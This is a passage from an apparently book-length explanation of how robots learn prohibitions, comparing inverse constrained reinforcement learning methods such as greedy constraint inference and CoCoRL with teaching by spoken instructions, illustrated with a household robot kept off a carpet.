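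The last row of the table shows how the inference can go wrong. The owner has forbidden only the carpet, but three kitchen runs are certain if both the carpet and the study are forbidden, so they favour that constraint over the correct one by 8 to 1. The only evidence against the study is that the owner chose the kitchen three times in a row, which happens by chance one time in eight if the owner is indifferent between two equally long detours. The calculation also treats each run as an independent choice. An owner who goes through the kitchen out of habit could produce thirty such runs, which would favour the wrong constraint by more than a billion to 1.

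### What stops the learner from forbidding everything

The study illustrates a general problem. Forbidding something that appears in no demonstration can only lower Z(C), so it never makes the demonstrations less probable. Scobee and Sastry point out that if the learner may forbid any set of states and actions, its best choice is always to forbid everything the expert did not do. The resulting robot could only repeat the demonstrations. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) calls the problem ill-posed because different constraints explain the same demonstrations equally well. The learner needs some further reason to prefer one of them.

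One such reason is simplicity. The learner can apply a penalty for every item it forbids, so that it adds a ban only when the ban is worth more than the penalty. In the carpet example, a ban's worth is the natural logarithm of its factor, which after three runs is ln 103 ≈ 4.6 for the carpet ban and ln 8 ≈ 2.1 for the additional study ban. Any penalty between these two numbers gives the right answer. With a lower penalty the learner also forbids the study, and with a higher one it permits the carpet. The recordings don't determine what the penalty should be.

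Another reason is that prohibitions are rare. The derivation above treats every constraint as equally likely before the robot has seen anything. Stocking and colleagues instead use Bayes' rule to estimate whether the expert's avoidance of a region is a coincidence. Let p be the probability, before any demonstration, that the region is off limits, and let Φ be the probability that an expert free to enter it would do so in a given run. After N runs that all avoid the region, Bayes' rule gives

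$$P(\text{off limits}\mid N\text{ runs})=\frac{p}{p+(1-\Phi)^N(1-p)} .$$

If the robot starts by giving each room a 10% chance of being off limits, three kitchen runs raise that probability to 92% for the carpet. Once the robot takes the carpet ban as settled, an expert allowed to use the study would do so half the time, and the probability that the study is off limits comes to 47%. That is still too high, but well below the 8 to 1 odds (about 89%) that the recordings alone suggest.

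The learner can also limit the candidates in advance to a list of plausible rules. Stocking and colleagues add that the candidates should normally be of equal size, because a larger region can account for more of an expert's odd behaviour and so has an unfair advantage. They divided the possible states of a simulated pendulum into 100 equal cells, one of which was forbidden. With suitable settings, nine demonstrations were enough to place the forbidden cell among the five most likely candidates.

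Another remedy is to ask for a more informative demonstration. The owner can start the robot where the route through the study is shorter than the one through the kitchen. A run through the study would then show that the study is allowed, while another run through the kitchen would be strong evidence that the study is prohibited. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) automates this by choosing start and goal positions that should lead the expert to give such a demonstration.

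### The greedy algorithm

Scobee and Sastry keep the search small by considering one minimal ban at a time. A minimal ban rules out a single state, a single action or a single feature, such as "carpet", that several states share. The algorithm begins with no bans and repeats four steps.

1. For every candidate, it computes the probability that an agent under the current bans would break it at some point in a run. Ten visits in one run count once.
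2. It discards the candidates that some demonstration breaks, and picks the one with the highest probability among the rest.
3. It measures how much this ban would improve the match between predicted and recorded behaviour.
4. If the improvement is above a threshold, it adds the ban and starts again. Otherwise it stops.

The measure of mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the predicted distribution of trajectories equals the recorded one:

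$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_D\,\|\,P_C)=\sum_\tau P_D(\tau)\,\log\frac{P_D(\tau)}{P(\tau\mid C)} .$$

Picking the best single ban in each round may miss the best combination, but the shortfall is limited. After two rounds, the chosen bans remove at least 75% of the probability that the best pair could remove. This guarantee weakens with more rounds but never falls below about 63%.

When the living-room calculation includes the balcony again and the only demonstrations are kitchen runs, forbidding the carpet lowers the divergence by 1.54. Forbidding the study lowers it by another 0.68, and forbidding the balcony by 0.02. At the threshold of 0.1 that Scobee and Sastry chose, the algorithm would forbid the carpet and the study but not the balcony. More kitchen runs would not change these numbers, because the divergence depends only on the proportions of the different runs. Extra demonstrations help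 because one of them is likely to eventually go through the study, after which the algorithm can't forbid it.

Scobee and Sastry saw the same pattern on a 9-by-9 grid. An agent had to get from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right one, moving in any of eight directions, and shorter paths earned more. The hidden constraints included forbidden cells, moves and features. From 100 demonstrations, the algorithm correctly identified bans of all three kinds. With fewer demonstrations or a lower threshold, a larger share of the bans it chose were false. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, its predictions could fit the demonstrations extremely well even though many of the bans were wrong, so a good fit does not prove that the learned constraints are right.

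The algorithm missed one real prohibition, which was that the agent could not move diagonally up and to the left. The demonstrations did not contain this move, but they probably would not have contained it even if it had been allowed, because it leads away from the goal in the bottom-right corner. The learned constraint was therefore too narrow, and no number of further demonstrations of the same task would have corrected it.

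In a second test, Scobee and Sastry divided a floor into one-foot squares and had 16 volunteers walk around an obstacle on it. They first recorded people crossing the empty floor and learned the reward from those paths instead of assuming it, so any later change in the paths had to come from the obstacle. The algorithm found an obstacle in the middle but marked only some of its squares, because marking those already made the others unlikely to be visited. It also marked three empty squares. A lower threshold could have marked the rest of the obstacle, but it might also have marked more empty squares.

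Sometimes nobody has recorded such a baseline, and the experts have different preferences. In *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026) mixed 20 unlabelled runs from two simulated experts on a 6-by-6 grid. One expert liked grass, the other liked rocks, and neither could enter water. Their method cycles through estimating which expert produced each run, fitting each expert's preferences, and adding bans greedily. It correctly identified water as forbidden. The experts' different preferences helped, because one expert's dislike of water wouldn't explain why both avoided it. The method also banned several ordinary tiles that neither expert had any reason to visit.

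### From a list of cells to a neural network

A robot with many joints has infinitely many possible states, so an algorithm can't check them one by one. In *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, whose title has become the name of the field, Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021) replace the list of states with a neural network. In their illustration, an agent in a simulator can reach its goal over either of two bridges, and the lower one is quicker. The expert takes the upper bridge because in the real world a lion sits on the lower one. The simulator doesn't include the lion, so the agent can learn to avoid the lower bridge only from the expert's detour.

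The network ζ takes a state and an action and returns a number between 0 and 1, close to 1 if it judges the pair to be allowed. Training alternates between two stages. First, an agent learns by trial and error to earn as much reward as it can while staying within what the network currently allows. Then the researchers compare the agent's runs with the expert's and change the network's parameters θ in the direction

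$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla_\theta\log\zeta_\theta(\tau_i)\;-\;\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M}\nabla_\theta\log\zeta_\theta(\hat\tau_j),$$

where the τ_i are the expert's runs, the τ̂_j are the agent's, and ζ of a whole run is the product over its steps. The first sum raises the network's output wherever the expert went, and the second lowers it wherever the agent went. In the living room, the agent would begin by driving straight over the carpet, and the output for the carpet would fall. In the next round it would divide its runs between the kitchen and the study. The two sums would then partly cancel in the kitchen, but in the study only the second would apply, so the output there would fall too. To counter this, Anwar and colleagues add a term that rewards outputs close to 1, which favours few bans.

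The researchers tested the method on two simulated robots, the two-legged HalfCheetah and the four-legged Ant, whose state consists of 113 numbers. Both move backwards more easily than forwards, and the hidden constraint forbade them to go more than three units back. Agents trained with the method reached the expert's level of reward, as did agents trained with an adapted imitation method. But the constraint learned by the imitation method forbade too much. This became clear only when the researchers applied it to other robots, which could then hardly do their tasks.

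Liu and colleagues note that where the agent's runs overlap with the expert's, the two sums oppose each other, which slows learning and can make the network classify safe states as unsafe. Training also requires an agent that repeatedly tries forbidden behaviour. This is harmless in a simulator, but many real systems don't have one.

### Learning without unsafe recordings

*Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, October 2026) presents a method that learns the constraint from safe expert recordings alone. It needs no simulator, because it first uses the recordings to train a model of how the robot moves. It then takes 24-step stretches of the expert's behaviour and makes 64 altered versions of each by randomly changing the actions. The robot never has to carry out these versions, because the model predicts where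 each would have led and how much reward it would have earned, including an estimate of later reward. The method keeps the versions predicted to earn more reward than the expert and trains a neural network to treat them as forbidden.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the expert's run is the best of all permitted runs, and some altered stretch would earn more than the expert did from the same starting point. If that stretch broke no constraint, the expert could have followed it, continued in the best permitted way, and done better than the best permitted run. That is impossible, so the altered stretch must break a constraint.

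In the living room, this rule marks the carpet as forbidden but not the study, because a six-step route through the study is no better than a six-step route through the kitchen. The maximum likelihood calculation got this case wrong. However, the proof assumes that the expert acts optimally. If the owner once took the balcony for fresh air, the kitchen and the study would look forbidden too. The learned model and the estimate of future reward can also be wrong. Zhang and colleagues checked the altered stretches against the true constraints on five simulated robot tasks and found that at least 92% of the stretches contained a violation.

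The altered stretches show that something near the expert's path is forbidden but not where the forbidden region begins. For this, Zhang and colleagues use the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, which hold at the optimum of a constrained problem. Let c be a function that is negative where the robot may go and positive where it may not. Leaving aside the terms for the robot's laws of motion, the conditions are

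$$\nabla r=\lambda\,\nabla c,\qquad \lambda\ge 0,\qquad \lambda\,c=0 .$$

If moving in some direction would increase the reward r but the expert does not move that way, then λ must be positive. This is possible only where c = 0, so the expert must be at the edge of the forbidden region.

An ablation tested how much each part contributes. For a mixed collection of recorded steps, the table shows the share that each version would permit and the share that the true constraint permits.

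| Robot and hidden constraint | Truly permitted | Altered stretches only | Optimality conditions only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, forward speed | 77% | 0% | 99% | 68% |
| Ant, joint speeds | 63% | 0% | 89% | 53% |
| Hopper, foot angle | 45% | 0% | 59% | 24% |
| HalfCheetah, position | 51% | 0% | 39% | 36% |
| Walker, forward speed | 26% | 0% | 69% | 20% |

With only the altered stretches, the network forbade every step, the same problem that the unrestricted search had. With only the optimality conditions, it permitted too much on four of the five tasks. Combining the two came closest on average, but the network still permitted less than it should have on all five tasks, and only about half as much as it should have on the Hopper.

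Zhang and colleagues compared their method with ICSDICE, an earlier method that also learns from fixed recordings but needs some that may contain violations. In four simulated mazes, the learned forbidden region overlapped with the true one by 71% on average (the area they share divided by the area they cover together), compared with 43% for ICSDICE. On the five robot tasks, the final agents committed 35% to 97% fewer violations. For the Ant with limited joint speeds, violations fell from 82 to 15 per 1,000-step episode, and the reward rose slightly. The Walker still broke its speed limit in 74 of 1,000 steps. In the robot tests, the constraint came from safe recordings only, but the agents that had to obey it learned their task partly from recordings that could include violations.

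All these results assume that the learner has the correct formula for the reward. When Zhang and colleagues replaced it with a neural network trained to predict the reward, the Ant's violations under the joint-speed limit rose from 15 to 89. They fell only to 67 when the researchers also trained the network to match how the true reward changes from one state or action to the next, which again required the true formula.

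## How much teaching each way needs

The owner can say "Keep off the carpet" in a few seconds. Steering the robot through the kitchen three times takes longer and leaves the robot unsure whether the study is off limits too. This suggests that one sentence can replace many demonstrations, because it states the prohibition outright instead of leaving the learner to infer it.

The argument depends on three conditions that people usually meet without noticing. The owner and the robot must share the concept of a carpet, the owner must find a word for it, and the robot must be able to tell whether the floor in front of it matches that word. A robot whose only sensor measures distances to walls and furniture can't tell carpet from floorboards, so the sentence is useless to it. The kitchen runs still give it some information, because it can record where it went and where it didn't.

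### Teaching by chat and teaching by replay

*Show or tell?* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2023) compared the two ways of teaching in an online game for pairs. In each eight-second round, the learner steers a figure around the screen and collects objects worth plus or minus one point. Only the teacher can see the points. After each round, the teacher either types messages to the learner or replays the round while the learner watches. After ten rounds, the learner says which of the eight kinds of object (blue or pink, square or triangle, solid or hollow) are good and which are bad.

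In the first experiment, with 416 people, the researchers varied the *Boolean complexity* of the rule that determined the points. A rule's Boolean complexity is roughly the number of feature words in its shortest statement. "Blue is good" has complexity 1, and "Solid pink shapes and hollow blue shapes are good" has complexity 4. The hardest rules had complexity 6.

Learners did worse on complex rules with either kind of teaching, but performance fell further among those who watched replays. Sumers and colleagues' regression implies that the odds of a correct answer were about 1.2 times as high with language as with replays for the simplest rules, 2.3 times for the intermediate ones and 3.6 times for the hardest.

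Learners who watched replays also tended to infer a simpler rule than the true one, though the evidence for this is weak (p = 0.045). Someone who sees the teacher collect mostly triangles may conclude that all triangles are good and that nothing else matters. Some teachers may also have simplified hard rules on purpose, since a rough rule already earns points.

The game taught people which objects were good or bad, not which were prohibited. A bad object loses the player one point, and a player may willingly accept that loss to reach three good ones. The other experiments on human teaching below also taught categories rather than prohibitions, so all of these experiments are evidence about prohibitions only to the extent that learning a prohibition resembles learning a category.

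In simple cases, just a few examples can teach as much as a sentence. In *How many observations is one generic worth?*, Tessler, Bridgers and Tenenbaum told some adults that "Feps have white wings" and showed others between one and four white-winged birds called feps. They then asked how likely the next fep was to have white wings. The sentence made people about as confident as seeing two or three birds that a scientist had deliberately pointed out. The researchers expect the number to be higher for broad categories such as mammals, where learners would also need more varied examples. Prohibitions are harder to demonstrate than white wings, because a run through the kitchen doesn't show that the carpet is forbidden.

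### When the teacher can't see what the learner sees

Sumers and colleagues suspected that language did well because teachers could refer to colours and shapes. In a second experiment, with 568 people, they hid these features from half of the teachers, who could still see where the good and bad objects were. The learners saw everything.

Teachers who had to use words now resorted to describing places and past moves, such as the top left corner or the first three objects the learner had picked up. Such messages apply to one screen and don't help much on the next. These teachers wrote more text than the others, but their learners understood the rule much less well. Even with the simplest rules, these pairs scored lower than pairs who used demonstrations. One teacher listed the value of every object in every round, which shows that language could still convey the information, but doing so took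 a lot of effort.

Hiding the features hardly affected demonstration. Most teachers played as well as they could, and 75% of all replays earned the highest possible score. A teacher can do that without knowing what the good objects have in common, but the learner has to work it out. With the intermediate rules, learners who watched replays rated the game harder than their teachers did.

*Show or Tell?* (Sumers, Ho and Griffiths, 2020) had found the same pattern in an earlier experiment, which used objects worth between −10 and 10 points. The table shows the learners' average final scores after ten rounds.

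| Teaching method | Teacher saw shapes, colours and values | Teacher saw values only |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 100 | 59 |
| Demonstration | 98 | 105 |

People who played without a teacher also scored 59 on average, so chatting with a teacher who couldn't see the shapes and colours didn't raise the average score. When the teacher could see them, chat and demonstrations led to similar scores but taught different things. Learners who watched demonstrations tended to value circles in general. Only learners who chatted with a fully informed teacher gave enough weight to the more specific rule that one colour of circle was worth the most.

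These results imply that an owner and a robot need to share the concept. A robot that can't distinguish carpet from floorboards is in a similar position to the learners whose teachers couldn't see the colours, except that here the learner lacks the information. The owner could instead describe the area by its position, but that description would fail once somebody moved the carpet.

### Finding the words

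A teacher may not name a concept even when the learner shares it. Chopra, Tessler and Goodman (2019), in *The First Crank of the Cultural Ratchet*, had one person learn an invented species from 50 labelled pictures and then explain it to a partner in an online chat. Both then took the same test on 50 new pictures. The partners, who had seen none of the labelled pictures, were on average only 5.3 percentage points less accurate. The conversations also took 57 seconds less than studying the pictures, partly because the teachers had to click on all 50.

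The few large failures came mostly from odd descriptions. One teacher described a species of bug defined by having no wings as "like a worm". An absence is awkward to describe if the missing part doesn't come to mind.

The students also picked up their teachers' mistakes, because language passes on what a teacher believes, whether or not it is correct. Students disagreed with their own teacher on about 11 of the 50 test pictures, compared with 13.5 for a different teacher who had taught the same species.

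Each species took about five relevant messages to teach, so it is a slight exaggeration to say that one sentence taught as much as 50 examples. Follow-up messages outnumbered initial explanations by 1,751 to 1,012. Teaching by language took little effort here partly because the student could ask questions.

Another limit of teaching in words is that the teacher has to think of each point that needs saying. In Sumers and colleagues' 2020 experiment, many of the fully informed chat teachers described the most valuable objects at once but said only later, or never, that triangles were worthless. An owner who demonstrates can keep the robot off the carpet out of habit, without thinking of that as a rule.

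### Prohibitions that nobody is tempted to break

Demonstrations are an extremely inefficient way to teach a prohibition when an expert would hardly ever do the forbidden thing anyway. Suppose the robot already knows that the carpet is off limits, and the owner also wants it to stay off the balcony. The routes through the kitchen and the study take six steps each, and the route over the balcony takes ten. An owner would rarely take the balcony route even if it were allowed, so a recording in which the owner avoids the balcony is only weak evidence that it is forbidden.

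The formula from Scobee and Sastry shows how weak. With β = 1, each run through the kitchen or the study multiplies the odds that the balcony is forbidden by

$$\frac{e^{-6}+e^{-6}+e^{-10}}{e^{-6}+e^{-6}}=1+\frac{e^{-4}}{2}\approx 1.009 .$$

If the odds start even, the robot needs about 250 such runs to reach 10 to 1 odds that the balcony is off limits. If it starts by giving that only a 10% chance, it needs almost 500.

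The number of runs depends on how much the forbidden route would have saved or cost compared with the other two.

| Length of the balcony route | Factor per run | Runs needed for odds of 10 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 steps shorter | 28.3 | 1 |
| 2 steps shorter | 4.7 | 2 |
| Equal | 1.5 | 6 |
| 2 steps longer | 1.07 | 36 |
| 4 steps longer | 1.009 | 253 |
| 6 steps longer | 1.001 | 1,860 |

Telling the robot "Keep off the balcony" takes four words in every row of the table. An owner who prefers to demonstrate can reduce the number of demonstrations needed by choosing a better starting point, but only if the house has one and the owner realises that the robot needs to learn about the balcony.

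Doubling β to 2, so that the expert follows the reward more strictly, strengthens the evidence about the carpet but weakens the evidence about the balcony, because a stricter expert would be even less likely to go there without a ban. The robot would now need about 13,700 runs.

No number of runs would be enough if the expert always takes the best permitted route. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) infers a prohibition only from routes that would have been better than the one the expert took. The balcony route is longer, so this method can't learn anything about it from this task. *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty* (2020) uses the same idea to define which forbidden states can be learned. The others stay unproven even after infinitely many demonstrations.

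Showing that something is allowed is much easier. A single run over the balcony would be enough, provided that the expert makes no mistakes. According to the 2020 paper, this holds for every safe state, because some optimal demonstration always passes through it. A few demonstrations can therefore show that something is allowed, but they can show that it is prohibited only if doing it would have been useful.

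Many serious prohibitions are hard to show through demonstrations. A household robot must not put the cat in the washing machine, but watching its owner do the laundry a thousand times gives it almost no evidence of this, because the owner would have no reason to put the cat in even if it were allowed. The owner could convey the ban in one sentence, but may not think to say it.

### Showing on purpose

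The balcony calculation assumes that the owner is only trying to cross the room. People behave differently when they know that somebody is learning from them. In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues had 58 people move across a grid with orange, purple and cyan tiles. Players knew which colours were safe, and they lost two points for each step on any other colour. Half of them only had to reach the goal, while the other half knew that a partner would watch them and then use what the partner had learned on a new grid.

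The players who were only doing the task took efficient routes. Those who were showing it deliberately crossed different safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when plain white ones were available, and sometimes went back and forth between two safe colours. On average, they returned to an already visited tile 1.38 times, compared with 0.10 times for the players who were only doing the task. A standard learning algorithm recovered the true values of the colours better from the runs of players who were showing the task, even though it treated every run as an ordinary attempt to earn points.

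The runs also helped human learners. In *Communication in Action*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020) showed new participants recordings of both kinds. Deliberate showing multiplied the odds of a correct judgment about a colour by about 1.5. Telling participants that the player had been trying to communicate multiplied the odds by a further 1.14.

The model behind these experiments describes a teacher who imagines what an observer would conclude. Ho and colleagues wrote it for rewards, but the same formula can be used for a constraint C:

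$$P_{\text{show}}(\tau\mid C)=\frac{P(C\mid\tau)^{\alpha}}{\sum_{\tau'}P(C\mid\tau')^{\alpha}} .$$

P(C | τ) is the probability an observer would assign to C after seeing the run τ and assuming it was ordinary behaviour. The number α measures how consistently the teacher picks the most informative runs.

This changes the balcony calculation. Take α = 1 and an observer who starts with even odds on whether the balcony is allowed. If it is allowed, a run over the balcony proves so, while a run through the kitchen leaves the observer at about 50%. Under the model, an owner who wants to teach this will take the balcony about half the time, although it is the longest route. If the balcony is forbidden, the owner will never take it. A robot that knows it is being taught can double the odds of a ban after every run that avoids the balcony, so the odds pass 10 to 1 after four runs instead of 253.

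The saving depends on the strong assumption that both of them have the balcony in mind. An owner who has never thought about the balcony will leave it out for no particular reason, and the robot will wrongly take the omission as a message. In the tile game, everybody knew that exactly three colours were in question. A robot in a house could do thousands of things, and an owner can't demonstrate every permitted one. Deliberate showing can rival a sentence when the teacher and the learner share a short list of possibilities, and a sentence is often the easiest way to give them that list.

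### The cost before the first sentence

One objection is that language takes a lot of teaching overall, and that a new sentence may seem to need little only because most of the teaching has already happened. The adults in the chat experiments had spent years learning words such as "pink" and "triangle". The HazardWorld agent trained on hundreds of sentences with programmed masks, and on thousands of maps, before it could respond to a new sentence.

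In *Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems*, Yu, Goodman and Mu (2023) removed the head start that a shared language gives by using simulated agents that began without one. The teacher knew how many points each colour and shape was worth, and the student had to pick the best of three objects. One kind of teacher sent ten initially meaningless symbols from a vocabulary of 80. The other sent two demonstrations, each showing three objects and the teacher's choice among them. Every pair of agents trained together for 128,000 games.

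With three colours and three shapes, the students who received demonstrations did better on new point values. With four or more of each, the students who received symbols did better, and their lead grew as the task got harder. Yu and colleagues suggest this is because the number of possible demonstrations grows much faster than the number of facts to convey. Going from three to six of each raises the number of features from 6 to 12, while the number of possible sets of three objects rises from 84 to 7,140.

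Language also worked better than demonstrations when the teachers had little experience. After training on only 5% of the possible point values, teachers who used demonstrations had students who did no better than chance. In the run the researchers analysed, the teacher who used symbols sent only two different messages, yet students taught this way still did well above chance. Each message apparently gave a rough summary, such as which colours were better than others.

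The simulations partly answer the objection, because they show that language has an advantage in harder tasks even without centuries of human convention behind it, and even when demonstration gets the same amount of training. But 128,000 games is a lot of training for a code that covers at most a dozen colours and shapes, and in the simplest task the code did not outperform demonstration.

Whether the earlier cost matters depends on how many prohibitions there are to teach. Suppose that teaching the robot to understand language costs F, that each sentence then costs s, and that each prohibition would otherwise take n demonstrations at a cost of d each. For K prohibitions, language is cheaper overall if

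$$F+Ks<Knd,\qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad K>\frac{F}{nd-s} .$$

Suppose F equals the effort of giving 5,000 demonstrations, and a sentence takes as much effort as one demonstration. For prohibitions like the one on the balcony, which take 253 demonstrations each, language requires less total effort once there are at least 20 prohibitions. For prohibitions like the one on the carpet, which take two each, it requires less only when there are more than 5,000. The objection is therefore strong for a machine that needs to learn a few prohibitions on tempting acts, but it weakens as the prohibitions become more numerous and the acts less often tempting.

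A developer can train a language model once, and millions of owners can then use it for many purposes besides prohibitions. Each owner's share of F may therefore be tiny, though somebody still has to connect the words to the particular robot's sensors. General training doesn't always make that connection well, as shown by the CLIP scores that hardly changed with negation. An owner can also combine the two methods, since a few words can reduce the number of demonstrations a robot needs.

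Counting runs alone understates what teaching by demonstration requires. The method of Chou and colleagues also needs a formula for what the expert is trying to minimise in each task and a model of how the robot moves. Human learners, like Hart's boy in church, get the equivalent from experience.

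## Whether a prohibition carries over to new tasks and places

The effort of teaching matters less if the robot can keep using what it learned. That depends on what changes, and researchers use "transfer" for at least four kinds of change. The owner may give the robot a new task in the same house. The layout may change, as when the owner moves the carpet into the kitchen. The physical rules may change, as when the owner polishes the floor and the robot needs longer to brake. Or a new kind of object may appear, such as a rug.

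A robot can also learn different things from the same demonstration. It can copy the expert's policy, doing what the expert did in each state. It can infer a reward, a single score under which the expert's behaviour is the best possible, with no separate constraint. Or it can infer a constraint and keep it separate from the task's reward. The table compares these three with a prohibition stated in a sentence.

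| Change | "Keep off the carpet" | Copied policy | Inferred reward | Inferred constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New task: fetch a book from the study | Still applies | Drives to the old goal | Works while the penalty exceeds the gain | Works, but may forbid the study too |
| New layout: carpet now in the kitchen | Applies if the robot can recognise carpet | Drives over the carpet | Works if the penalty attaches to carpet, not to a position | Works if the ban attaches to carpet, not to a position |
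| New physical rules: polished floor | Still applies, but the robot must work out when to brake | Brakes too late | May no longer favour the right route | May be too broad or too narrow |
| New kind of object: a rug | Depends on whether "carpet" includes rugs | Ignores the rug | Depends on the features the robot uses | Depends on the features the robot uses |

The new layout is difficult because the forbidden squares were all carpeted, in the middle of the room and next to the sofa, and the kitchen runs fit a ban on any of these features. If the robot has learned a ban on positions, it will avoid bare floor in the living room and drive over the carpet in the kitchen. A demonstration recorded after the move could correct this, because the carpet would no longer be in its old position.

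### A penalty that is too small for the next task

A robot that infers a reward has to treat the ban on the carpet as a penalty. Each step subtracts 1 point and the kitchen route takes two extra steps, so any penalty above 2 points explains why the owner went round. Suppose the robot infers a penalty of 3 points, and the owner then sends it to a socket that is five steps closer over the carpet. Crossing saves 5 points in steps and subtracts 3 for the penalty, so the robot crosses. A constraint with a limit of 0 would keep it off the carpet however many steps crossing would save.

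Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, analyse this difference formally. They compare constraint inference with reward correction, in which the learner knows the task's reward and adds a correction that makes the expert's behaviour optimal. They prove that a transferred constraint keeps the agent safe to the extent that the safety-critical acts are the same in the old and new environments. A correction offers no such guarantee, because a change in the reward or the physical rules can cancel it. Their experiments support both results.

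However, constraint inference needs more training data. Yue and colleagues prove how many samples are enough for each method, and the number for constraint inference is larger by a factor of 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor, a number just below 1 that gives later steps less weight. That factor is 100 for γ = 0.9 and 10,000 for γ = 0.99. Both sample counts are upper bounds that leave out constants, so the gap in practice may be much smaller. Constraint inference uses the extra samples to estimate whether each act the expert avoided would have earned more than what the expert did, a comparison that reward correction doesn't need.

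An inferred constraint can also be too narrow for a new task. Yue, Li and Liu (2024), in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, define the smallest set of bans that explains an expert's behaviour. This set leaves out acts that would have earned less than the expert did, so it would miss a real ban on crossing the balcony if that was the longer route. The omission does no harm until the owner asks the robot to fetch something and the shortest route crosses the balcony. The instruction "Keep off the balcony" would have covered that task too.

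### CoCoRL: mixing what several experts did

Many methods of constraint inference work only if the expert's goal is known. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents CoCoRL (Convex Constraint Learning for Reinforcement Learning), an algorithm that learns from experts who have different, unknown goals but respect the same limits. Drivers, for example, take different routes and like different speeds but must all avoid crashes.

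CoCoRL describes behaviour by a list of features, such as driving too fast or too close to another car. For a policy π, it computes the expected discounted total of each feature over a run:

$$\mathbf f(\pi)=\mathbb E_{\tau\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\,\mathbf f(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

It assumes that each cost is a weighted sum of the features, with unknown weights φ and an unknown limit κ. Now take two safe policies, π₁ and π₂, and a robot that chooses between them at random before each run, following π₁ with probability λ. Its expected cost is

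$$\lambda\,\phi\cdot\mathbf f(\pi_1)+(1-\lambda)\,\phi\cdot\mathbf f(\pi_2)\;\le\;\lambda\kappa+(1-\lambda)\kappa=\kappa .$$

The mixture is therefore safe too. This holds for any weights and any limit, so the learner doesn't need to know them.

CoCoRL permits every policy whose feature totals match those of some mixture of the demonstrations. If each demonstration's feature totals are plotted as a point, the permitted region is the *convex hull* of the points, the smallest shape without dents that contains them all. Each flat side of the hull corresponds to a cost function with a limit. A standard safe-learning algorithm can then use these limits to search for the best permitted policy for a new task.

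Suppose Anna drives too fast 10% of the time but never too close, Ben drives too close 20% of the time but never too fast, and Carla does neither. An even mixture of Anna and Ben drives too fast 5% of the time and too close 10% of the time, which must be safe if Anna and Ben are. On a graph of the two rates, someone who drives too fast 10% of the time and too close 20% of the time lies outside the triangle formed by the three drivers. That driver would be allowed if the law set a separate limit of 20% for each rate. But Anna, Ben and Carla would also comply with a law that limited the combined total, counting speeding double, to 20%, and the new driver would break it with a total of 40%.

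Lindner and colleagues prove this in general. For any policy outside the hull, there is a set of limits that all the demonstrations respect and that this policy breaks. The hull is therefore the largest set of policies the learner can guarantee to be safe without further assumptions. If the experts also act optimally, the learner can identify some policies as certainly forbidden, but it still cannot classify others.

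In CoCoRL, people choose the features. Suppose the only feature is the number of steps on the carpet. The kitchen runs all have a total of zero, so CoCoRL permits every route that avoids the carpet, including those through the study and over the balcony. If steps in the study are also a feature, that total is zero too, and CoCoRL forbids the study. The person who chooses the features therefore partly decides which aspects of the performance matter, as Hart's boy had to do in church.

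Lindner and colleagues also prove that inferring a reward alone can produce unsafe behaviour. Their example has two actions, which could be a robot's choice between two lifts. The robot may use each lift for at most half of its trips, so it must use both equally often. The inferred reward must be the same for both lifts, because otherwise the expert's even use of them would not be optimal. But then always taking the left lift is also optimal, even though it breaks the limit.

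Adding the same penalty to the rewards of several tasks doesn't solve this. Suppose the lifts are equally good for one task, but the right one is worth 1 point more for another. Even use is optimal in the first task only if the lifts have equal penalties, and in the second only if the right lift's penalty is 1 point higher, so no single penalty works for both. These proofs apply only when the limit allows some use of each lift. A total ban is simpler because a large enough penalty would usually enforce it, but the demonstrations may not show how large the penalty must be.

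### Tests on grids and at an intersection

Lindner and colleagues compared CoCoRL with three ways of inferring a reward, one of which received the true rewards behind the demonstrations. They also compared it with an idealised imitator that had perfect copies of the experts' policies and used whichever scored best on the new task.

On 10-by-10 grids with 20 goals and limits on how much the agent could visit 10 of the cells, CoCoRL was safe in every setting. None of the reward methods was safe, even when the goals and environment stayed the same. The imitator matched CoCoRL on the original tasks and with new goals. It became unsafe when the physical rules changed so that the agent, which had made a random move 20% of the time in training, always moved as intended.

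The other tests used a driving simulator with a four-way intersection. For the new task, the demonstrations contained only left and right turns, but the car had to go straight in the test. For the new environment, the other drivers were cautious in the demonstrations and aggressive in the test.

| Setting | CoCoRL | Idealised imitator | Inferred reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | Safe | Safe, with a higher reward than CoCoRL | Often unsafe |
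| Going straight | Safe | Much lower reward than CoCoRL | Many more violations |
| Aggressive drivers | Safe | Unsafe | Often unsafe |

The reward methods usually avoided crashes, because crashes also lowered the reward, but they ignored limits that conflicted with the task, such as the speed limit. Lindner and colleagues think the extra violations on the new task occurred because the learned penalty was no longer the right size, as with the carpet and the socket. CoCoRL also needed only about 5 hours of computing time per experiment, compared with 20.

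Two details make CoCoRL's results less impressive. With few demonstrations, it sometimes found no permitted policy and fell back on a controller that stopped before the intersection, which was safe but earned no reward. It needed about 200 demonstrations to reach high rewards. The researchers also gave CoCoRL only four features, which recorded speeding, driving too close, collisions and leaving the road. They left out a feature that recorded whether the car had gone straight. No demonstration showed a car going straight, so with that feature included, CoCoRL would have forbidden going straight until it received demonstrations of it.

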